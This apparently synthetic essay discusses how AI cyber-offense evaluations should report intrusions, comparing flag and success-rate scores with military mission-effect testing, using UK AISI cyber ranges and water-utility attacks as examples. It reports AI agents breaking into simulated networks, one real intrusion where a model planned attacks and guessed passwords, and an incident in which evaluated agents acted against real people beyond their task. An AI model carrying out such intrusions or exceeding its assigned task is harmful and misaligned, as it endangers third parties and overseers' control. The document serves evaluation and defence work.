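# Judging AI Intrusions by Their Effect on a Mission Rather Than by Tasks Completed

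## Two ways to report the same intrusion

AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers test whether AI systems can break into computer networks. They mostly report how many tasks the AI solved, how many steps of an attack it completed, or what share of its attempts succeeded. Military testers, who have long attacked their own side's systems, ask how the break-in affected the work those systems support. The two kinds of result can give readers very different ideas of the same intrusion.

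In an invented case, a town's water utility has one treatment plant and two pump stations. An evaluator copies the utility's network onto isolated machines, adds a simulation of the tanks and pipes, and asks some of the utility's staff to play the night shift. The attacker is an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it issue commands, read the results and choose its next move without human direction. The agent starts with access to one office computer. It finds an engineer's reused password and uses it to reach the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches the pumps at the north station. It changes the controller's password, stops the pumps and copies out a secret string that the evaluator had stored there.

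One report of this might read:

> Task solved. The agent recovered the secret string from the pump controller in three of five attempts.

Another, covering one of the three successful attempts, might read:

> The north station's pumps stopped at 1:00 a.m., and the operators could not restart them remotely. At 1:20 pressure fell below the safe minimum for 9,000 households. A technician reached the station at 3:10 and ran the pumps by hand. Pressure was back by 4:00. The utility's rules require a boil-water notice after a pressure loss like this.

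Both reports are accurate. An evaluator could write the first without simulating the water supply. The second depends on how full the tank was, how far away the technician lived and whether the pumps had a hand switch. If the tank had been fuller, the first report would be the same, but the second might mention only the technician's overtime.

The timings follow a real outage in Clayton County, Georgia. CBS News reported in *Clayton County issues boil water advisory after overnight pump station failure* that pumps failed at around 1 a.m., that crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m., and that the utility had to tell customers in four communities to boil their water because of the drop. By August 3, the utility was investigating an attack as the possible cause, according to 95.5 WSB's *Clayton County Water Authority investigating possible cyber threat after water disruption* (2026). Its officials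 believed that unauthorized activity "may have affected" their systems, according to CBS News' *FBI warns of cyber threats to water utilities*, so the cause remained unsettled. Everyone could see the loss of service within hours, while the suspicion of an intrusion became public later. An AI evaluator is usually in the reverse position, with a complete log of the intrusion and possibly no service to observe.

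Clayton County's trouble came during a wave of attacks on water utilities. The FBI and EPA (2026) warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27, and that some of the activity had degraded water operations. The FBI had seen the attackers target only two series of controllers, both from one manufacturer, but the effects varied. FOX 29's *New Jersey water departments targeted in cyber incidents; systems now secured* (2026) reports that two utilities temporarily lost some of their ability to monitor or manage equipment remotely, switched to manual operation and delivered water throughout. Some utilities elsewhere had pressure loss and flooding. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* counted more than 30 targeted systems in Minnesota alone, most of which kept operating manually. Investigators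 had not publicly attributed the attacks, so the wave is evidence about water systems, not about AI. It does show that knowing an attacker reached a controller is not enough to tell whether the utility kept delivering water.

### The terms

Evaluators call the secret string in the invented case a flag. They plant it in the test system, and an agent proves it solved the task by returning it. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, so the invented agent had five runs. A task completion score is any result stated as tasks solved, steps reached or share of runs that succeeded.

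The isolated network is a cyber range, a set of real or simulated machines on which people or agents can practise or test attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range for AI agents called *The Last Ones*. It simulates a corporate network, and the agent's objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones. Evaluators give the agent five independent runs and score its progress by milestone. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures success by the number of machines on which the agent gains the highest level of control. These tests are much closer to a real attack than a single puzzle is, but neither measure covers anything that the simulated company does for its customers.

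A mission is the work that an organisation must get done with the system under attack. The utility's mission is to deliver safe water at adequate pressure, and running the treatment plant is a means to that. An attack on the city of Braham, Minnesota, put its treatment plant out of action for nearly two hours, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, but city officials reported no effect on the quality or safety of the drinking water. An evaluator would record a failure if they took the mission to be keeping the plant running, but not if they took it to be keeping the water safe.

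The mission effect is the measured or estimated loss of the ability to do that work, whether the attack or the response to it causes the loss. Suppose the operators in the invented case had stopped trusting their controllers and shut down both pump stations. The south of the town would also have lost pressure, and that loss would count toward the mission effect even though the agent never touched the south station. A mission judgment is a finding that links an intrusion to its mission effect, such as "By stopping these pumps, this agent left 9,000 households without safe pressure for two hours and forty minutes."

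To judge whether that is a lot, an evaluator needs an impact scale, a set of levels that define how much loss counts as minor, serious or mission failure. The evaluator sets the levels before the test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can make the same outage look trivial or alarming. For the invented utility, "minor" might mean that staff lose their remote controls but pressure holds, "serious" that some district lacks safe pressure for more than an hour, and "mission failure" that the whole town lacks it for half a day. The run's impact was serious on this scale.

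### Capability, test effect and risk

Someone who claims that an AI system "can take down a water utility" may be talking about any of three quantities. Capability is what the agent can do, such as reach the controller in three runs out of five, on this network and with these tools. The test effect is what an intrusion did to the mission inside the test. Risk is how much harm to expect in the world, and it depends on facts that no test of the agent contains. A crude formula makes the gap visible:

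expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The task completion score is evidence about the chance of success, and the mission effect is evidence about the harm per success. Neither bears directly on how many people will try. In the invented case, 9,000 households without safe pressure for two hours and forty minutes make 24,000 household-hours. If criminals pointed such an agent at ten similar utilities in a year and succeeded as often as in the test, they would get into six, for an expected loss of 144,000 household-hours. If nobody tried, the loss would be zero, with the same agent, the same score and the same mission effect. And if those criminals could have got into five of the ten with no AI at all, then the agent's uplift, the difference it makes to what an attacker could do without it, is one extra utility, or 24,000 household-hours.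 (All of this supposes that ten real utilities would fare like the one in the test. The towns in Minnesota did not even fare like each other.)

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda object more generally to treating a completed task as direct evidence of risk, as many papers do. They point out that risk assessment ordinarily consists of identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and the test helps estimate the frequency. But the frequency also depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them hit many victims at once, demands little skill or gets past existing defences. The consequences depend partly on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

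One of their examples is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write convincing fraudulent emails. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably never held fraudsters back. They also allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, and their figures are now old. The example supports the logical point that a model's skill in a test does not show how often attackers use that skill, but it is weak evidence about what attackers do in 2026.

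Some attackers have since used AI against water utilities. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, analyses an intrusion at the utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the operation and write malicious tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analytical work. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) adds that the AI identified an interface to the industrial control systems as a valuable target, although nobody had told it to look for one. It then recommended guessing the interface's passwords and made the attempts itself, but they failed. An evaluator could fairly credit the AI with finding a possible way in, but it gained no control over equipment by that route, and one failed attempt is weak evidence of how the next will go.

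### Who reads the result

A developer deciding whether to release a finished model, to whom and with what safeguards, needs to know what difference the release would make. A mission effect, even a dramatic outage, doesn't show this without a comparison, such as the same attackers on the same range with an older model or no model.

Governments decide on behalf of everyone exposed. To decide whether to restrict a model, set security standards for utilities or pay for better defences, they need some idea of the total harm across many utilities, including those with nobody on call at night. A test on one well-run utility could mislead them badly.

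A defender, such as the manager of the utility, has no say over the release of the model and wants to know what to fix first. Often the manager can decide this without judging the effect on the mission. On July 30, 2026, CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, urged operators to take exposed controllers off the public internet as soon as possible, and a flag captured from such a controller would be reason enough to comply. The mission effect is more useful for more expensive choices. In the invented case, households spent an hour and fifty minutes of the outage waiting for the technician to arrive, a delay that the task completion score does not show. Knowing this, the manager may get more from a night rota, or from rehearsing manual operation (which federal agencies also advise, as WaterWorld notes), than from another firewall.

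### Who is on trial

The two ways of reporting come from different institutions. In the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of military systems under realistic conditions. DOT&E (2014) told testers to assess how well a unit could support its missions while under representative cyber attack, and DOT&E (2018) asked them to establish the "operational mission effects". *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), from the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, describes a wargame-like exercise for assessing such effects early in a system's development. AI testers began with capture-the-flag puzzles, many adapted from human competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from inside the UK's AI Security Institute, recounts how the institute committed early to automated tests, found capture-the-flag too limited and moved towards cyber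 ranges. Some exercises for human defenders already focus on the mission, as the military tests do. The SANS Institute, a training company that built a power-generation system for a NATO exercise, says in its publicity that keeping the system reliable "isn't a metric on a scorecard; it's the mission".

The main difference between the two traditions is that military testers assess the system under attack, while AI evaluators assess the attacker. Military testers hold a representative threat fixed and ask whether the unit, with its equipment and crew, can keep operating, whereas AI evaluators hold the network fixed and ask what the agent can do to it. An outage at a utility would therefore count against the utility in a military-style test, but would be evidence about the agent in an AI evaluation.

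The US military also tests its own cyber weapons. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) sets the Department of War's rules for these tests, effective July 15, and covers weapons that use AI to decide how to attack. Testers must consider the damage to the target, the spillover onto others, how easily an enemy could detect the weapon, and whether someone else could take it over and reuse it. They must also document the conditions in which it would fail to meet its mission requirements. These tests are closer to an AI evaluation than tests of a ship or an aircraft are. But the mission at stake is the commander's own, and the commander wants the attack to work and decides whether and against whom to use it. A developer who releases a model to the public leaves most of those choices to strangers. The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available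 software, so it would seem not to cover a public AI model used without changes.

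## What flags, steps and success rates measure

A task completion score requires a goal that a program can check. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides the flag, a long random string, behind a deliberate weakness in a machine, and a program compares the agent's answer with it. The agent scores 1 if the two match and 0 if it uses up its budget without a match. Nobody has to judge how good the attack was. The flag is practically impossible to guess, so a 1 is strong evidence that the agent reached the place where it was stored.

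One run is weak evidence of reliability, because a language model may act quite differently when it tries the same task again. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and average the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers run from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and recent models get five runs per task. AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones. On expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison that Digital Watch reports,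 Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

An average like this can hide which tasks a model is able to solve. A model that scores 50% on two tasks may solve one every time and the other never, or it may solve each half the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates these cases by defining reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, and reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Reach will matter more to an attacker who can keep trying.

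AISI also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the time for the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be, in expert time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and notes that two later models exceeded the trend.

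### Partial credit on a range

The security firm Irregular, describing its own benchmark in *CyScenarioBench*, says a model may do well on single tasks and still fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own errors. Cyber ranges test these abilities. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine to reach a database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

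If AISI had scored only complete attacks, every model before April 2026 would have received a zero. It therefore gives credit for each of the 32 steps, so an agent that stops after 16 scores 50%. The table shows the number of complete attacks, with the first nine rows taken from AISI's report on Mythos Preview and the last two from its report on the speed of progress.

| Model | Runs and token limit per run | Complete attacks |
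|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 runs at 10 million | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 runs at 10 million | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 runs at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 runs at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 runs at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 runs at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs at 100 million | 0 |
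| GPT-5.4 | 10 runs at 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 runs at 100 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 runs at 100 million | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 runs at 100 million | 6 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. But three complete attacks raised Mythos Preview's average. Its other seven runs stopped after about 18 steps on average, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average.

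Luck can also strongly affect a result based on ten runs. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65% (the usual 95% interval). If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45% on the range, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The later version was probably better, since it also completed a second range, with industrial equipment, that the first version had failed. But that failure was hard to interpret, because the agent got stuck in the office part of the network before it could show what it could do with the equipment.

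The Decoder reports that two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost complete The Last Ones simulation. It also reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), performs about as well as Opus 4.5.

AISI has since built harder ranges. On December 1, 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many of the usual recommendations for network defense and, unlike in The Last Ones, planted no route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure problem cut off the twelfth.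 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, but luck doesn't explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol.

Zero Energy is realistic, but its goal is much like a flag. The agent had to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use in place of the password itself. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a run succeeded if the model supplied the correct hash.

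### Compute, cost and stealth

A success rate depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent work. *How Inference Compute* handles this by plotting the score against the number of tokens used:

score at budget t = runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens ÷ all runs

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three runs succeed, after 2 million, 8 million and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The model's score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. An evaluator could publish any of these as the model's success rate.

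Performance was often still rising when the tests stopped. All ten models that *How Inference Compute* covers on flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and so were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off there at a low score, and the later version of Mythos Preview at a high one. A small token budget therefore tends to understate what a model can do, usually most of all for the newest models. AISI still keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends. Without it, recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate the 80% point. The low limit makes models easier to compare over time, but it assumes an attacker with an unrealistically small token budget.

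Budgets in tokens become more useful when evaluators convert them into money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

If the five runs against the invented water utility had cost $30 each, the three successes would have cost $50 apiece. Cost per success is most informative when success is rare. On one of Irregular's tasks, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. A run cost $3.81 on average, so the expected cost of a success was $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or $224. On another task, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, so a low success rate doesn't show that a model is harmless.

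These are averages, so an attacker may have to pay more. Someone who spends $224 on the first task can buy about 59 runs, and there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds. The calculation also assumes that failures have no consequences. Irregular accepts that this assumption fits criminals who attack many systems at once and don't care which ones they break into. It fits a spy with a single, closely watched target much less well, because one failed attempt can alert the defenders and close the way in. For the spy, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the price. Prices also fall over time, so Irregular suggests that evaluators publish token counts too. When a model never succeeds, they should also report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.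 *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly argues that peak scores are useful but incomplete, and that evaluators should measure what agents can do within a cost limit.

GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both had a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, so that measure doesn't show how much faster and cheaper the newer model was. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

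Stealth, the ability to avoid notice, is harder to score, and evaluators have published much less about it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for 22 short challenges covering network attacks, the discovery and use of software flaws, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run in the first two areas, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. In evasion, the two models were practically level at 52% and 51%. If this holds more widely, a model can get much better at breaking in without getting any better at hiding, and evaluators should not infer one ability from the other. But only some of the 22 challenges test evasion, so the score is weak evidence for a general claim.

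A range with monitoring would allow more direct measures, such as the number of alerts an agent sets off or how long it works before someone locks it out. The Last Ones provides neither measure, because it does not penalize an agent for actions that would trigger alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to a warning.

### The case for these scores

Once a range exists, these scores cost little to produce. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but twelve runs at around $168 each cost roughly $2,000 in model use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). By contrast, repeating the invented water test twelve times would require the utility's staff for twelve nights.

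The same evaluator would struggle to repeat the test exactly, because the staff would learn from the first night. By the fifth, they might send the technician out before the pumps stopped. A program can restore a range without people in it to exactly the same state before every run, which makes comparisons between models much cleaner. When GPT-5.6 Sol fails on a network and GPT-6 Astra succeeds, the evaluator can rule out staff fatigue as the reason. The outage at the invented utility depended on the tank's level as well as the agent's skill, so anyone who wants to know whether a new model is a better attacker has good reason to leave the tank out.

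Access is also useful for many purposes. An attacker who controls a company's Windows network might steal its files, encrypt them for ransom or shut down its systems. A test of whether the agent can take control is at least partly relevant to all of these outcomes, while a test built around one of them may be a poor guide to the others. This seems to me the strongest argument for the usual scores, because evaluators rarely know what the eventual attacker will want.

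Finally, defenders can use the scores as a warning before anyone gets hurt. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it. When the results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to repair weaknesses within hours. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also expected comparable abilities to appear in open-weight models during 2027, which gives defenders a rough deadline. The NCSC could give this advice without knowing what an intrusion would do to any particular organisation.

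Epoch AI notes that sceptics of earlier warnings point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but launched without a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because safeguards on public models and the time attackers take to adopt new tools could also explain the lack of a catastrophe. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 onwards, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The NCSC found that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. If so, cost per success may be a better guide to the present danger than the success rate on the hardest tasks.

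### What the scores leave out

A flag is worth one point wherever the evaluator puts it, so an agent gets as much credit for reaching a server that holds nothing important as for reaching the controller of a pump station. Difficulty tiers don't correct for this, because they rank tasks by the skill or time they require. A beginner may be able to take over a pump controller that someone has left open to the internet, and its loss can still cut off a district's water.

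Evaluators also tend to end a run just as the harm would begin. In the main protocol of *How Inference Compute*, a run with feedback ends at the first correct answer. If the invented agent had copied the secret string before it touched the pumps, the evaluator could have given it full marks and ended the run while the water was still flowing. The evaluator would then have seen none of the events after the break-in that made the second report in that example worth reading.

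When a real attack happens, people want to know what it disrupted. After an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, the department announced on November 27, 2026 that some online services were disrupted. IBTimes UK reports that payments continued as normal and that the department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. Claimants could learn from this what had stopped and what hadn't, and a count of the attacker's steps would not have helped them. An AI evaluator, however, could learn almost nothing from the announcement about how capable the attacker was.

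Defenders could change the outcome at several points. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team would have had time to notice something, though it is unknown whether it would have. Haigh cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that assessments probably need active defenders now that agents have outgrown simpler tests. They add that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. That dependence is a serious problem for comparing models.

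Flags, steps and success rates don't measure how quickly a victim recovers. The NCSC advises organisations to keep tested backups and to rehearse their response to an attack. A company that did both might be back at work in a morning, while one that did not might take a month. An agent that broke into both networks by the same route would get the same score for each.

The score may also leave out damage that the agent does on the way. An agent that crashed three servers and locked out half the staff before finding the flag would have solved the task, and so would one that left everything running. The damage may also extend outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people, well beyond their task.

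Sometimes the agent reaches the goal by a shortcut, and then the score can mislead even about capability. AISI had meant the agents on Zero Energy to start outside the company's defences and break into its outward-facing machines first. But a mistake in the setup of a router let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and go straight to protected services. AISI acknowledged that the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur reports, though they still had no login details. It plans to test starts from outside and inside separately. The 12 out of 12 therefore says more about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do after getting in than about whether it can get in. An evaluator finds this sort of problem by reading the logs, since the hash is just as correct either way. (A mission judgment would not solve the problem. If an agent can stop a simulated water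 supply only because somebody misconfigured a router, the evaluator has measured the effect of an attack that might never have got that far.)

A test becomes less informative once models get perfect scores on it, because it no longer shows the limits of what they can do. Evaluators call such a test saturated. The Decoder reports that every leading model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer rank them. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but the Astra models saturated it on first use. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

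One response is to make harder tests. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets agents to work on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score the difficulty of whole operations, which the firm developed partly because models were nearing the maximum scores on single-task benchmarks. Harder tests can clearly still measure differences in how well models break into systems. But on networks where the best models already get in every time, a slightly higher access score will tell the owner very little, and the owner's remaining questions are about what happens after a model gets in.

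### When the flag is stolen data

Someone might object that The Last Ones already measures a consequence. Its agent has to steal data from a protected database, and a company whose data is stolen suffers a loss even if the test doesn't simulate its customers.

For secrecy, I think this is largely right. When an outsider copies a confidential file, the theft is itself the harm, or at least the part of it that can't be undone, and it happens inside the range, where the evaluator can see it. An evaluator who reports three thefts in ten runs therefore tells the reader more about consequences than one who reports three captured passwords. Success in Zero Energy is further from a consequence, because the agent could finish without opening any research files.

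The number of thefts doesn't show how harmful each one would be, though. The agent completes 32 steps out of 32 whether the database holds medical records or parking permits. Average step counts can also mislead. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never completed the attack, so the company would have kept its database. Descriptions of the full attack also differ. AISI says it runs through to "full network takeover", while *How Inference Compute* gives the theft of data as the objective. A company could recover from these in very different ways, but the score doesn't establish which one it has suffered.

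Theft does not necessarily harm the mission either. A parts supplier whose customer records leak may still ship every order on time the next morning, and most of the harm will fall on the customers. Similarly, the Department for Work and Pensions kept paying pensions while it investigated whether the intruders had taken any information. An evaluator would have needed to check separately whether information was stolen and whether payments continued.

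The evaluator of a range like The Last Ones could close part of this gap with little effort by stating before the test what the database contains, who needs it to stay secret and how much of it an attacker would have to take to do serious harm. That would be enough for some data. But if the database holds a research company's trade secrets, the loss might be sales that go to a rival three years later. The evaluator would have to estimate such a loss, because no run on the range will last long enough to show it.

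## How military testers judge an intrusion by its effect on a mission

US military tests include the staff and daily work that AISI's ranges lack. Testers attack a system while its usual operators carry out a mission, then report how much of the mission the operators could still do.

### The rules since 2014

In August 2014 Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, told the armed services' test agencies to treat cyber attack as rigorously as the missiles and artillery they had included in tests for decades. His memorandum, DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), replaced an earlier six-step procedure with two stages, a cooperative assessment and an adversarial assessment. It covered every system under his oversight that could send or receive digital information, even one that exchanged data only through a USB port.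 Any system with a two-way connection to an outside network had to undergo both stages.

Gilmore counted the operators and maintainers, their training and their procedures as parts of the system. A crew's not knowing how to carry on when its computers fail can therefore count against the system, just as a weak password can.

DOT&E (2018) replaced these rules with a memorandum of the same title. Under the 2018 rules, testers assess whether the system enables its operators to carry out "critical missions and tasks", so someone has to decide which missions are critical. DOT&E also cited a Pentagon definition of resilience, which requires missions to be ready for the loss or degradation of their information systems.

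In February 2025 the Pentagon replaced the 2018 memorandum with the *DoD Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*. The US Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) summarises the guidebook in its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025). The guidebook has checklists for planning a test and lists the data required for each of the two assessments. The Pentagon meant it as interim guidance until joint guidance could cover both operational tests and developmental tests, which engineers use to find and fix faults while building a system.

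That joint guidance does not seem to have appeared. The closest document is the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February 25, 2026. But it covers only developmental tests and states that these do not replace operational ones. OPTEVFOR was still using the guidebook in October 2025, so the guidebook is probably still the current guidance for operational tests.

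### Starting from the mission

Navy testers first break the system's missions down into tasks and link each task to a measure of performance. They then list the components whose loss would directly affect the mission. OPTEVFOR tells them to look for network switches and USB ports, and for words such as "processor" and "controller" in the description of the system. They should also consider anything that touches the system from outside, such as a maintenance laptop or a software update. If they find no defence against an expected threat, they must acknowledge in writing that the system has only a limited ability to withstand that threat.

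Suppose a unit flies a surveillance drone along a coast. Its mission is to report each ship's position to a command post within five minutes of sighting it. The positions pass through a relay server, and a separate machine stores the drone's video for training. An attacker could wipe the stored video and the crew could still report ships, but slowing the relay server may stop the mission even though it destroys no data. The testers would put the server on their list of critical components and might leave the video store off it.

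Teams can do some of this work in a table-top exercise, where they talk through possible attacks, but OPTEVFOR warns them not to substitute it for a test.

OPTEVFOR advises planners to start this work at least nine months before the test, and a warship or a global communications system may take more than twelve. Getting the system's documents usually causes the biggest delay. Someone evaluating an AI agent could skip the Navy approvals and briefings that take up some of this time. But the planners also spend it learning how the system supports its mission, and anyone copying a real water utility for an AI agent to attack would have to learn much the same things.

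The planners also have to agree on what the attackers must leave alone. The program office that is buying the system, the owner of the ship or aircraft, or a technical authority can declare a component off-limits, and the testers then can't even scan it. The usual grounds are danger to people, disruption of real operations, irreparable damage to the equipment and damage to its surroundings. A shortage of spare parts isn't a good enough reason. The right to declare components off-limits gives the program office, which has a stake in a good result, some power to protect the weakest parts of its system from the test. The Navy limits that power by requiring the office to give its reasons in writing and find another way to evaluate the component. The test plan must also disclose a limitation if the restriction stops the testers from collecting data they need.

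### The cooperative assessment

In the cooperative assessment, testers search for weaknesses openly, with full access to the system and its engineers available. DOT&E told them to read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, scan the network and try to crack passwords. They also check basic precautions, such as whether administrators close old accounts promptly and keep backups.

When the testers try an attack technique, they record where they started, how long the attempt took and whether it succeeded, which is close to what an AI evaluator reports. The testers also grade the technique's difficulty. DOT&E's low grade is for techniques that someone without formal training could use, the medium grade is for those that need some training and material support, and the high grade is for those that need state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state has.

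AI agents make these grades harder to apply, because the grades rest on the assumption that an attacker's training limits what the attacker can do. If Sperisen and colleagues are right that agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices, some techniques that deserved a medium grade in 2014 would now deserve a low one, because many more people could exploit the same weakness. A tester could update the grade by checking whether novices with an agent can carry out the technique.

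In the drone unit, the testers find that a maintenance laptop still has its default password, and that anyone using the laptop can connect to the relay server and change its settings. Neither finding shows yet that the crew would fail to report a ship.

The testers can use what they learn here when they later attack as an enemy would. This saves them from spending a short test on reconnaissance that a real enemy might carry out over months. But if the attack on the drone unit succeeds, the testers will have shown what a well-informed enemy could do, not how likely an enemy is to become that well informed. AISI's result on Zero Energy has a similar gap because of the router mistake.

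### The adversarial assessment

For the adversarial assessment, DOT&E called for a team certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) to attack the unit in ways that match what intelligence agencies know about real enemies. Meanwhile, the unit carries out a representative mission with its normal operators, network and traffic. Its defenders also take part, including those who watch the network from elsewhere. DOT&E's May 2018 guidance adds the help desk, the training and the manuals. The help desk matters because the first sign of an intrusion can be a complaint about a slow computer, and someone has to recognise that it could be an attack.

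OPTEVFOR's attackers follow storyboards, outlines of an attack that they write after the cooperative assessment. The storyboards portray an insider, an outsider or a "nearsider" (presumably someone who can get physically close to the system but has no right to use it). The attackers explore the system, scan it for weaknesses, exploit them and then use the access they gain. They aim for a mission impact, which OPTEVFOR defines as an effect that "denies or degrades the system's capability to conduct its mission".

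DOT&E wanted the attackers to go beyond gaining access and try to cause mission effects "by fully exploiting vulnerabilities". In the drone unit, the attackers would have to use their access to the relay server, and the crew would have to cope with the result.

When a system is too fragile or too important to attack, or when the attackers fail to get in, testers can use a white card to simulate the missing step and still see how the unit reacts. DOT&E told testers to use white cards only when necessary. It also allowed tests on cyber ranges that it had approved as representative. OPTEVFOR is wary of using a range in place of a ship or an aircraft because operators may not respond there as they would at work, and without authentic responses it may be impossible to reach a verdict.

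### What the testers record

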